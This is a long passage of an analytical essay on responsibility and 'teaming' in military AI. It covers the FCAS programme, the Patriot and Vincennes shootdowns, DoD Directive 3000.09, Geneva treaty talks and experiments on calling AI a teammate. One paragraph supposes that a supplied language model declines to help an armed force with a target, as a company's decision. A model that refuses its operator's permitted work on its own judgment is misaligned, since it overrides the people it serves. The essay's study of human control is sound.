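Ernst's main case is the Future Combat Air System (FCAS). France and Germany launched it in 2017, Spain joined in 2019, and the three planned to have it in service around 2040. In another chapter of *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, Jens Hälterlein examines how some FCAS designers imagined responsible AI. In 2019 Airbus and Fraunhofer FKIE, a German research institute, set up a working group on the subject with ministries, academics, think tanks and churches. The group's members were all German, so its ideas can't be assumed to represent those of the whole project.

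The computer scientist Wolfgang Koch, a leading member of the institute, argued there that AI would give people more control because it would partly clear the "fog of war". In place of meaningful human control he proposed "accountable responsibility", under which the design must guarantee that "always a distinct 'somebody' is responsible". Koch describes machines as tools that extend a person's perception and will. To prepare people to use them, he relies on *Innere Führung*, the German armed forces' philosophy of leadership, which expects soldiers to act from conscience and take responsibility for the democratic state they protect. He also wants displays that prompt operators to reflect. His account is the clearest example of the two-party picture, in which a free person controls a tool.

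The group built a demonstrator to test these ideas. In one scenario, drones look for enemy air defences, and an operator sees two vehicles in an aerial image. The software identifies one as a Russian SA-22 air-defence vehicle with a probability of 83 percent, and assigns the other a probability of 79 percent. A magnified view marks a gun and a radar on the first vehicle. Green ticks appear beside the rules of engagement and signals intelligence, and the operator can click to review or investigate.

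Hälterlein doubts that this makes anyone responsible. Operators have to trust the software unless they investigate every vehicle, which would lose the speed that justified using it. Airbus engineers had written of this trade-off between human intervention and efficiency. Marking the gun and the radar also doesn't explain why the software identified those shapes as a gun and a radar, and with neural networks even specialists can't trace this in detail.

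That last demand is too strict. Doctors responsibly rely on blood tests whose chemistry they couldn't explain, provided someone has measured how often the tests are wrong. The operator needs to know whether, in similar terrain, about 83 of every 100 vehicles with that score really are SA-22s. The display that Hälterlein describes doesn't show this.

Hälterlein's point about thresholds is stronger. On a busy street the software would have to leave out most vehicles, so someone has to choose the score above which it shows a vehicle as a likely target. With a threshold of 80 percent, the second vehicle in the demonstrator would disappear from the operator's list. At 75 percent both would appear, but on a real street the list would also include more vehicles that aren't targets. Whoever sets the threshold therefore decides which vehicles the operator considers. Hälterlein concludes that people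 and algorithms produce right and wrong decisions together, and that it would be unfair to hold the operator fully accountable for lethal errors. He also concludes that states need binding law, because training and careful design aren't enough.

The threshold illustrates what distributed agency gets right. It would be misleading to say that the operator alone, or the software alone, decided to ignore the second vehicle. But the decision still came from a single number that somebody set, and a log could record who set it and when.

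### A cloud without its fighter

Schad and De Ruiter (2026), in *France and Germany abandon joint fighter jet project*, reported in June that France and Germany had given up the fighter at the centre of FCAS because the companies couldn't agree. Airbus and France's Dassault had quarrelled for years over leadership and intellectual property, according to Sprenger (2026) in *German, Spanish FCAS companies rally to preserve breakthrough fighter tech*.

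The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, then refocused the cooperation on the network. *From Fighter to Cloud* (Tran, 2026) describes the new aim as a combat cloud for command and control over air, land, sea and space. On 17 July Merz repeated that work on the cloud would continue (Xinhua, *German, French leaders pledge closer defense cooperation*, 2026). A German official called the cloud the project's core element, though Shephard Media's *FCAS future fighter jet collapse* also raises the possibility that keeping it is a "face-saving" measure.

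Archambault (2026), in *The Restructuring of FCAS*, published on 1 July by the German Council on Foreign Relations, reports that contracts for the engine, sensors and cloud had expired or were about to, and that most work had stopped. He calls talk of simply continuing parts of the programme "illusory" and says any further work would need new objectives and possibly new teams. As of mid-July 2026, then, the cloud had political backing but no settled plan.

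Work on the network stalled because it depended on the machines the network was meant to connect. According to Archambault, the companies could start on the cloud and sensors with only general information about the fighter, but they couldn't build demonstrators until its design was settled, which never happened. This counts against Ernst's view, although the politicians' decision to drop the aircraft and keep the network might seem to support it.

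Airbus had suggested that each country build its own aircraft and use the same cloud software, as defence-industry.eu's *Germany and France move to end joint FCAS fighter project* reports. Chatham House's *The FCAS fighter jet looks like it’s dead* (2026) says this might work, since France needs a fighter that can carry nuclear weapons and land on an aircraft carrier and Germany doesn't. French and German pilots would then act on information sorted by the same software. The two air forces would have to agree on settings such as the threshold for a likely target, or accept that their pilots might see different targets on the same street.

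### The people outside the cockpit

Designers make many of these choices years before an operator arrives. In *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, Suchman recalls a distinction the computer scientist David Parnas drew in the 1980s, during the debate over American missile defence. Testers can show that a program meets its specification, but showing that the specification suits the conditions of a real war is much harder, because nobody can rehearse those conditions properly. A program can therefore work exactly as designed and still fail, and its operator may have no way of knowing that the designers made a false assumption.

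Data workers contribute less visibly. Bode points out that even before anyone uses a learning system, its abilities depend on repeated rounds of human labelling. If the people labelling images had never seen a farm truck with a water tank on the back, they might have marked several as missile launchers, and the software would repeat their mistake in every village. In DASH-3, a contest between people and software, the company with the best score had prepared the briefing material for its program, so the software's side also relied on human work.

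A maintainer can have just as much effect. Suppose a technician loads last month's file of enemy radar signatures into a drone, but the enemy has since captured some friendly radars and started using them. The drone will report those radars as friendly, and a pilot could trust that report without doing anything unusual.

Suppliers can decide whether a system exists. Dassault reportedly demanded 80 percent of the work on the FCAS fighter, which the company denies, and neither the German chancellor nor the French president could get Dassault and Airbus to agree. Archambault puts most of the blame on the governments, because nine years into the project they still hadn't agreed on what the aircraft was for. If that is right, much of the companies' power came from the governments' failure to agree.

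Stopping a project is different from controlling how an armed force uses a finished product. A company that has sold a missile can't stop a pilot from firing it, but a company that supplies a language model may keep more control, because it can write conditions into the contract, train the model to decline certain requests, change it in an update or withdraw it. When US Central Command used Claude through the Maven system, two companies, Anthropic and Palantir, were between the operator and the model's answer. If a model used this way declined to help with a target, the operator might experience it as a machine refusing an order, but the refusal would largely carry out a company's decision.

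A supplier has little power over an armed force that can switch to another model within a week, but a force that has built its targeting around a single model may have to accept the supplier's conditions or lose months switching. Governments can also write contracts that forbid changes without their consent. The relationship between operator and machine is therefore partly one between a government and a company, and calling the machine a teammate or a tool leaves out the company.

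Suchman extends the network further to include everyone "in whose names warfighting is conducted". Her example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Katharine Gun, a translator at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, leaked an American memo that asked for help in spying on United Nations delegates before a vote on the war. Prosecutors charged her under the Official Secrets Act, then dropped the case in 2004 after her lawyer threatened to use it to examine whether the war was legal. Gun never handled a weapon, and the invasion went ahead despite the leak and very large protests. Suchman argues that meaningful human control should include control over the decision to go to war, and possibly refusing to use any weapon in an illegal war.

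She is right that a perfectly supervised strike can belong to a war that nobody should have started. But voters can't check a target list, and a parliament doesn't control each missile just because it authorised the war. If "meaningful human control" has to cover both the decision to go to war and each strike, it needs a separate test for each. Otherwise, a government could answer a complaint about a careless strike by pointing to the vote that authorised the war.

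### Whether everyone escapes blame

If agency is spread among operators, designers, data workers, maintainers, companies and voters, each of them can say that someone else made the decision. Koch demands "a distinct 'somebody'" partly in response to this danger.

Bode is most open to the charge when she recommends that armed forces acknowledge human-machine teams as independent systems and therefore new entities. A commander could welcome this, because such an entity can't be questioned in court or imprisoned. At the end of the brief, she answers that recognising distributed agency doesn't mean giving up on human agency over military decisions, and that people must remain capable of exercising it. She also cites legal scholars who would share responsibility among the people who design and use a system. Weber and Suchman had similarly insisted on defining human responsibility within the joint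 arrangement.

The answer works if armed forces do the mapping that Bode recommends in enough detail to identify individuals. Suppose a drone attacks a school bus because the software gave it a score of 81 percent and the threshold was 80. Investigators who considered only the operator and the machine would probably blame the operator, who clicked to approve the attack. With a good map, they could also identify the officer who lowered the threshold from 90 the week before, the tester who had warned against it and the company that never included school buses in its data. More people would have to explain their decisions, and the officer would find it harder to shift the blame to the operator.

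A bad map, recording only that targeting had moved some distance towards "machine agency", would describe a trend and identify nobody. Kropp and Renner's version of the theory fares worst, because if nobody can assign responsibility to separate actors, a better record wouldn't help. Koch's version guarantees somebody to hold responsible, but that may be whoever happened to be sitting at the screen. Distributed agency can help investigators find the people who contributed to a strike, but deciding how much each should answer for requires rules about duty, knowledge and the power to have acted differently.

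## Responsibility: who answers when the joint action goes wrong

Official inquiries into military accidents have to apply rules of this kind, so their findings are a good test of the critics' fourth premise, that only people are responsible. The clearest cases come from air defence, where crews have worked with highly automated systems for decades. American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

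### Patriot, 2003

Early on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado returning from Iraq began descending towards an air base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming directly at them. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen in the Tornado.

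The British board of inquiry found that the crew had followed the rules for self-defence, and it listed eight contributory factors. Most trace back to people who were not at the battery that night. The programmed criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, but the board thought they should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. The Army had trained crews to react quickly and trust the system, and had not concentrated on false alarms. If this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The procedures for returning aircraft did not account for the batteries' locations. The Tornado's identification equipment had also failed, probably without warning in the cockpit.

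*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports US Central Command's simpler explanation, that the failed equipment had led Patriot to misidentify the aircraft. Central Command found no negligence by the crew, and nobody faced charges or discipline.

Ten days after the Tornado was shot down, a Patriot missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, explains that after the first accident, units left the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby so that someone could check again before anything fired. Electromagnetic interference then produced a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your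 launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The missile searched for a target with its own seeker and found the fighter.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports a harsher official summary, which said that two batteries had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had violated launch procedures. White's father, a former combat pilot, said, "I personally do not hold these young men responsible," according to a Washington Post report preserved in the AI Incident Database.

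The two accidents made up 18 percent of Patriot's engagements in the war, by the U.S. Army Research Laboratory's count. Figures from the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, help explain why. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in thirty days, while Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. If the software mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile on only one sortie in 10,000, a hypothetical rate, it would produce about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so roughly three alarms in ten would be wrong. The people who taught the crew to trust the software had years to work this out, which nobody could expect the crew to do in one minute.

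Hawley had also warned them of the dangers in a 1992 paper, and a member of the Army's investigating team later told him that it had "predicted everything that happened". But after the 1991 Gulf War the Army reduced crews' experience and training. In a 2003 briefing, quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for twelve years and that some of the skills needed to track other aircraft had "atrophied".

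### Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. Seven minutes later the ship shot down the airliner with two missiles, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis system, which combined radar, computers and weapons, had recorded the whole flight. Fogarty (1988) could compare these tapes with the crew's accounts in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655*.

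| | What Aegis recorded | What crew members reported |
|---|---|---|
| Identification signal | Only a code in the mode that civilian aircraft use | A military code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Altitude shortly before launch | Rising from about 11,000 to almost 13,000 feet | Falling, with several people recalling about 7,800 feet |
| Speed at launch | 385 knots | 445 knots, in the ship's later report |
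| Path | Inside the 20-mile-wide civilian air route | Veering off the route into an attack |

The military code was probably a real signal from a different aircraft. An operator had left the query equipment pointed at the airport for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on, so an aircraft on the ground may have answered. The reports of a descent are harder to explain. One sailor kept calling out that the airliner was descending, eventually shouting it, although the display at that station would have shown a climb. Navy medical officers suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person convinced of one story unconsciously distorts the evidence to fit it. Fogarty also thought the sailor might have confused altitude with range.

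The officer advising Captain Will Rogers on air threats passed the reports on without checking his own screen. Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of the aircraft, and he spent most of that time watching the gunboats. When another officer suggested that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgment.

Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* summed up the leaked findings in its headline, but the Navy placed little blame on the men. Fogarty found no negligence and recommended no discipline. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, sent the air-warfare officer a letter of censure for failing to check the reports. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended withdrawing it, and the defense secretary agreed. Crowe held Iran mainly responsible because it had let an airliner fly into a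 gunfight.

The two cases call for opposite remedies. A Patriot crew that trusted its screen less might not have shot down the Tornado. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on his system's data. "Keep a human in charge" would therefore have been poor advice on the Vincennes, where people were in charge and misreported correct data.

The equipment did contribute, though. Rogers's large screens couldn't show altitude, and the operator had to re-aim the query equipment by hand as the target moved. Fogarty recommended looking at changes to both. Designers who make correct information easy to miss share responsibility for the mistake, even when the system performs as designed, as Crowe wrote that Aegis did.

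### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside, this person absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected. Public accounts focused more on the pilots' errors than on the years of automation that had left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

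The label fits only when someone takes the blame for an outcome they lacked control over. The Tornado's crew and the battery that shot it down both had little control over what happened, but the inquiries blamed neither. The tactical director in the F/A-18 case fits much better. A setting on someone else's equipment turned an order that sounds like a preparation into an order to fire, and the board then faulted the director for not cancelling the shot in time.

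The air-warfare officer on the Vincennes is a harder case. He was doing several jobs under great stress, and he relied on people he had reason to trust. But his console showed the correct altitude, so he had more control than the tactical director. One can think the letter of censure was fair and still think the Navy should have examined its displays just as severely. Elish's term is useful for raising the question of control, but it misleads when people apply it to every operator who gets blamed.

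### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines would sometimes leave nobody responsible for what they did. Robert Sparrow, who later proposed the minotaur as the better image of human-machine teams, applied a similar argument to weapons in 2007. Combined, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had enough knowledge of it and control over it.
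2. A learning machine acts on rules that it has drawn from data or experience, so neither its programmer nor its commander can foresee everything it will do.
3. When it kills the wrong people in a way that nobody could foresee, it is therefore unfair to hold the programmer or the commander responsible.
4. The machine isn't responsible either. Sparrow's reason is that punishment requires something that can suffer.
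5. A just war requires that someone can answer for each death, so using such weapons is wrong.

The usual reply is that commanders are responsible for the systems they choose to field. Suppose tests show that a drone misidentifies one vehicle in 200, and a commander sends it to attack 400 vehicles in a district full of farm trucks. The commander can expect about two mistaken attacks without knowing which ones they will be. The commander is responsible for accepting that risk, much as a person who lets a dangerous dog loose in a park is responsible for the bite without having chosen the victim. The third step fails in such cases because the commander knew about the danger, even without knowing who would die.

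This reply works only if somebody has measured the error rate in similar conditions, told the commander and left the commander free to refuse the system. A Patriot battery commander uses the equipment the Army issues, so generals and officials made the real choice years earlier. If everyone tested carefully and a failure still occurred, perhaps nobody is to blame.

But the fifth step requires more than warfare with ordinary weapons provides. Central Command found no negligence by the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, and neither country's published findings held anyone else responsible for the two deaths. Sparrow could reply that a person had at least decided to fire. That is a real difference, but a person who decides on bad information they could not check may not be to blame either.

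Blame is only one part of responsibility. A person or an institution can owe an explanation, a repair or compensation without being to blame, and a state can always owe these things, whatever its machines have learned to do. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed on Flight 655, without admitting legal liability, although its own inquiry had found nobody culpable.

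Neither Patriot nor Aegis learned in Matthias's sense. They followed rules that people had written, and their makers could have predicted what they would do with a given track. Responsibility for these accidents became hard to assign because many people had each made a decision that looked defensible from their position. Armed forces already had this responsibility gap before learning machines, which may add a new one.

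### What the rules require

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, sets American policy on such weapons. The Congressional Research Service (2026) traces the directive to 2012 and reported in March that the January 2023 revision was the latest. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That judgment includes deciding when, where and how to use a weapon, so a person doesn't have to approve every shot. Senior officials must also review some proposed autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

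The directive requires everyone who authorizes, directs or operates such a weapon to act "with appropriate care" and to follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*). It gives no duties to the weapon. But "appropriate" is a flexible word, and Hawley's experience with an older requirement for "positive human control" is discouraging. He writes that nobody ever clearly defined it, and that officials would declare it satisfied when it meant little more than "a warm body" at the controls.

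The directive may be about to change, or may already have changed. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the secretary of defense to update it within 90 days and review it every year. CSIS discusses treating the whole chain from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system in its own right, which could bring targeting software that now drafts options for commanders under the directive. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for tightening the existing definitions instead, because people already confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". CSIS's suggestion matters more for responsibility, because rules that cover only the drone that fires barely address whoever set the threshold that put a vehicle on the target list.

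International rules are less developed. States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons. They met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 to consider what could become the basis of a new instrument, as *Regulating 'Killer Robots'* (Travers, 2026) reported beforehand. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the 128 parties couldn't agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

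Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) relays the Guardian's account that the talks broke down shortly before 5 a.m. on 21 November. More than 100 states wanted new law, and seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led a push to negotiate a treaty within a year. Russia's objections were enough to block this because the convention works by consensus. The conference instead asked states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations.

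The states had agreed in 2019, in a set of non-binding principles, that people must keep responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Existing law is consistent with this. The law of war binds states and individuals, a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions makes a state responsible for all acts of its armed forces, and courts can try a soldier or a commander. None of these rules makes a machine responsible. The governments in Geneva disagreed about what people should have to do.

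### Whether meaningful human control can be kept

Many of those who want a treaty would base it on meaningful human control, a disputed standard. The political theorist Elke Schwarz lists its usual requirements in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control* (2021). Under this standard, the operator should make a conscious decision with adequate information about the target, the system and the setting, and should have training and enough time to step in. The system should be predictable, transparent and tested.

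By that list, the crew of the battery in Kuwait were in the loop but had little meaningful control. They could have held their fire, but they couldn't see the wider airspace and had one minute to decide.

Schwarz doubts that better procedures can fix this when a weapon relies on AI. The limits she sees are cognitive, because the software influences what operators notice and how they think; epistemic, because they can't follow how a neural network reached its result; and temporal, because they can't keep up with its speed. She objects to treating such a system as a tool ready for use, because it also changes the user. This is close to the idea of distributed agency, but Schwarz concludes, more bleakly, that the system gradually closes off the room people need for moral judgement.

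Her argument is stronger on speed than on the claim that control must shrink, because designers can decide where people intervene. Hawley complained that Patriot's automatic mode offered few "decision leverage points", and the Defense Science Board asked for changes to the software, displays and training that would give operators more oversight. After 2003 the Army taught crews to question the system's classifications. None of this guarantees good judgement, but it suggests that some of the lost control was a design choice.

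In a 2023 article attacking the standard, the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argued that people in combat are biased and irrational, and that fighting without human control promises less unnecessary death. He wrote that, as far as the law of war is concerned, "humans are the problem, not the solution". Objections based on dignity or moral judgement would forbid autonomous weapons even if they killed fewer civilians. Heller also denies that a weapon "decides" to kill as a person does, since a human has determined what kinds of target it will attack. Older weapons already attacked targets without their users' knowledge. The CAPTOR mine, for example, waited on the seabed and released a torpedo when it detected a submarine.

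Schwarz and Renic replied in 2025 that critics think soldiers can understand what killing someone means, not that soldiers are good. They argue that programming a weapon in advance, when nobody can know each target it will engage, isn't the same as deciding to kill in the moment. They also question Heller's evidence, because one accuracy figure of about 95 percent came from a company's own material and another came from a promotional video for a product that detects concealed weapons in places such as shopping malls. They aren't reassured by human approval either, citing a description of people authorizing as many as 80 targets an hour, which leaves 45 seconds for each.

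Flight 655 only partly supports Heller. Stressed people ignored accurate data, but accurate data doesn't guarantee a correct decision. Crowe noted that Aegis couldn't identify the type of aircraft. An operator had labelled the airliner "unknown-assumed enemy" as soon as it was over water, it was heading for the ship, and it never answered the warnings. A program designed to fire on any aircraft that met those conditions would have shot it down even with a perfect reading of its altitude. Crowe thought the altitude report alone probably hadn't settled the matter, though Crist thought the last such report might have been pivotal. The case supports letting machines take measurements and making those measurements hard to ignore, but it gives less support to letting machines judge intent.

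Missile defence provides the better argument for letting some systems fire without approval at the moment of firing. In 2003, Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and the Defense Science Board judged eight engagements successful and the ninth probably so. After Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force required permission for every shot. Hawley thinks this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because ballistic missiles often arrive before anyone can ask for permission, and that it was lucky no more came. Requiring a human decision each time could have led to many deaths.

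Control in such cases must come earlier, when people limit what the system may attack, where and for how long. This control is reasonable if the limits are tight and someone keeps checking the conditions behind them. Automatic fire at incoming missiles is much easier to defend over an empty sea than beneath thousands of friendly flights. Heller's remark that a person determines the targets then becomes a requirement that this person be identifiable and have done the job carefully.

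### Who answered

Under the current rules, the fourth premise is true. Heller and his critics both accept it, since neither side thinks a weapon can be guilty of a death. Unlike Patriot and Aegis, a current AI agent could answer an investigator's questions about what it did and why. Its answers might be useful evidence if someone checked them against the logs. But the agent would not owe compensation, and retraining it would still be a repair rather than a punishment.

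The Tornado report also weakens Kropp and Renner's objection that nobody can assign responsibility for joint action to separate actors. Each of the eight factors involves something that could have been different, such as the classification criteria, the crews' training or the route home, and an armed force knows which of its offices handles each. The published summary listed the factors but named nobody. Inquiries often name nobody for good reason, to encourage witnesses to be frank and to prevent the next accident, but this leaves the question of accountability to others.

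The three shootdowns killed 293 people, and hardly anyone answered for them. The inquiries led to one recommended reprimand and one letter of censure, which the defense secretary withdrew. Critics are right that machines can't share responsibility, but assigning it only to people still left almost no one in particular responsible. To do better, an armed force would have to record before the fighting starts who approved the criteria for identifying a hostile missile, who accepted the rate of false alarms and who could have refused.

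## Whether the word misleads, and what could replace it

The critics' fifth premise is that words such as "teaming" and "teammate" lead people to overlook that armed forces divide authority and responsibility unequally between people and machines. This is a claim about how the words affect people, so doctrine and accident reports can't settle it. A good test would be to describe the same machine to one group as a tool and to another as a teammate, and compare how carefully each group checks the machine's work and whom they blame when something goes wrong.

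Few researchers have run such a test, and almost none of the evidence comes from armed forces. Horowitz and Kahn's study of 9,000 people identifying aircraft doesn't help here, because its instructions described every adviser as a team member.

### The same documents under three labels

In the largest relevant experiment, *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) asked 1,261 managers in human resources and finance to review and sign off documents containing deliberate errors. Some managers read that an AI tool had produced the documents, others that an "AI employee" had, and others that a human employee had. The documents were identical, so only the label varied.

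Across the whole sample, the label made no statistically detectable difference to any of the main outcomes. Differences appeared only among the 23 percent of managers whose organizations already listed AI agents on their organizational or workflow charts. In that group, managers who read "AI employee" caught about 37 percent of the errors, compared with 44 percent for those who read "AI tool", a relative drop of 16 percent. They were also 22 percentage points more likely to ask for another review. They assigned about 9 points less of the accountability to themselves and 8 points more to the AI system.

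This result is close to what the critics predict, but it comes from only about 290 people divided among three labels. An effect that appears in one subgroup but not on average is also more likely to be a fluke. The managers in the subgroup also worked more often for large firms and were more enthusiastic about AI, so the experiment doesn't show that the charts made them sensitive to the label. Wiles and colleagues think a label matters once an institution backs it with a formal role. If they are right, armed forces have more reason to worry than most employers, because they assign almost everything a designation and a place in a unit.

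*Adding AI to the Org Chart*, the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's summary of the study, reports that the managers checked work most carefully when they believed a human had done it. This doesn't fit the critics' usual explanation, that "teammate" earns a machine the trust people give to a human teammate. Managers may instead have treated the AI employee's draft as somebody else's responsibility, without the doubts they would have about a person. One manager said that when their organization's AI agent, Kevin, gets something wrong, people ask, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?" It would be more useful to ask who gave Kevin the task and who checked the result.

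### A Navy game with sixty players

*Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022) describes the closest thing to a military test, an experiment funded by the US Air Force. Sixty people played Strike Group Defender, a game designed to train US Navy personnel to defend ships against missiles. Each had a partner at a second computer, either a person working for the researchers or an apparently autonomous program. The researchers told half the players that the partner was a teammate and the other half that it was a tool they could direct or bypass.

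Players whose partner was described as a "teammate" gave higher ratings on six of ten scales, including trust, cohesion and confidence, but they did not score better in the game. With only 30 people given each description, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in performance. Also, only the "tool" group was told that they could bypass the partner, so those players may have felt less interdependent because they actually were, rather than because of the label.

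The description also mattered about as much for human partners as for the program, so the experiment provides no evidence that the word "teammate" has a special effect on how people see machines. Walliser's 2017 dissertation, *Social Interactions with Autonomous Agents*, appears to report the same experiment, so it isn't independent support.

Changing the task seems to have more effect than replacing the word "cooperation". In *The Perception of Teamwork With an Autonomous Agent Enhances Affect and Performance*, Mead, Walliser and Shaw (2017) created a team by making the partners' tasks depend on each other, which improved both ratings and performance.

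### Blame, rank and stars

People don't always shift blame onto a machine they work with. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports four experiments about lending, with 1,801 participants. In one, people imagined approving loans with either a human colleague or an AI system. After reading that an audit had found their team responsible for discriminatory lending, they rated their own responsibility from 0 to 100. Across the experiments, participants assigned the human about 10 points more responsibility when the partner was an AI system than when it was a person.

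The lending study and the study of managers made different comparisons, so both results can be true. A manager may feel more responsible when working with a machine than with a colleague, and still feel less responsible for the work of an "AI employee" than for the output of an "AI tool". Only the comparison between "employee" and "tool" tests the effect of the word. The lending result suggests that an operator paired with a machine could be blamed more than one paired with another operator, and so be more likely to become a moral crumple zone.

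In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), players decided how much to contribute to a group, and some had a teammate labelled as AI. Players' contributions followed the group's behaviour, and the AI label didn't predict how much they gave. Players with the AI teammate regarded it as part of the team but saw its role as closer to a tool's, so people can evidently use the word "team" without forgetting that a member is a machine.

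Rank may have a stronger effect than the word "teammate". *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* states its main result in its title. Participants worked with artificial teammates of different ranks, and some explained their blame in the terms people use for officers. One "expected more from 3-star agents", while another excused a low-ranking agent as the "least experienced". A program's rank doesn't show how experienced it is, so these participants were judging the agents partly by their rank. An armed force that gave its drones ranks could change who gets blamed for a mistake without changing anything else about the drones.

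### Robots with names

Johnson (2024), in *Is there a Human in the Machine?*, makes a broader argument about anthropomorphism, the tendency to attribute human traits to nonhuman things. Johnson accepts that human-like cues can help a pilot anticipate what a drone will do, but argues that soldiers who overestimate a machine may become complacent and may make it a scapegoat when it fails. Calling a machine "ethical" also blurs the difference between a machine that behaves within moral rules and people who use it morally. Johnson also suggests that soldiers might come to value an AI teammate above an enemy's life.

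Johnson's example of complacency doesn't depend on anthropomorphism. Drivers with anti-lock brakes drove faster and closer to the car in front than drivers without them, though people don't think of brakes as colleagues. People can become complacent just because a device usually works, so a plainer name might not make them more careful. Johnson also concedes that when a machine behaves like a human, people might hold its designers and operators more responsible. The suggestion about enemies' lives is the most speculative, since it draws on research into lonely people's attachment to chatbots during the pandemic.

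Some evidence, much of it anecdotal, suggests that soldiers become attached to robots. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, repeats two stories from a 2009 news report about bomb-disposal troops. One soldier, with tears in his eyes, took a damaged robot to a repair shop and asked whether it could put "Scooby-Doo" back together. Another ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a disabled robot. The second soldier may have had a practical motive, because a unit without a robot may have to send a person to the next bomb.

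Julie Carpenter looked at this more systematically by interviewing 23 US military bomb-disposal personnel for a study completed in 2013. Some had named their robots and felt angry or sad when they lost one. They said these feelings didn't affect their decisions, though people aren't always good judges of that. The robots were mostly remote-controlled and did little on their own, so attachment doesn't require a machine that acts like a partner. It seems to come from depending on the robot in dangerous work, and banning the word "teammate" probably wouldn't prevent it.

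### What the word is good for

Defenders of the vocabulary can point to its effect on designers and testers. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organization that advises the Pentagon, proposes a framework for testing the team as well as its members. Testers would measure how well the person and machine coordinate and what they achieve together. They would also look for matching measures of each member, so that if they assess a person's attention and judgement, for example, they also assess how the machine processes information and makes decisions.

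Such a test can find failures that separate tests miss. Suppose a drone turns as its program requires but reports the turn four seconds later, while its pilot, flying nearby, needs the report within two. Both may pass their separate tests and still collide. Someone who thinks of them as a team is more likely to check the timing.

Shaw ran a second experiment with 60 players. Before the Navy game, some set goals and clarified roles with their partner, while others played an unrelated cooperative game. The players who had discussed goals and roles gave higher ratings on nine of ten scales and did better on all three measures of performance. Everyone had a teammate, so the benefit came from working out who would do what. Engineers can ask for that without using the word "teammate", as they do in coactive design.

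The word might also help soldiers accept a useful system, such as a good AI assistant that a pilot would otherwise switch off out of fear. The "teammate" description did raise trust in Shaw's first experiment. But the label doesn't depend on how reliable a machine is, so it could just as easily raise trust in a bad one. In Purdue University's *Teammate or tool?*, the psychologist Harris-Watson says that organizations probably call AI a teammate because they expect better cooperation, but that "research has not shown that yet".

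Giving operators information about accuracy is a better way to match their trust to a machine's reliability. In another experiment that Shaw describes, 161 students supervised four simulated drones that identified targets. For some students, one drone was right only 70 percent of the time and the others were always right. Students who knew the accuracy rates and received feedback trusted the faulty drone less than the other drones, while students without this information trusted all four about equally. Knowing the rates didn't fully remove the faulty drone's effect on how well students used the good ones, but it did more to help them tell good drones from bad than any name shared by all four could.

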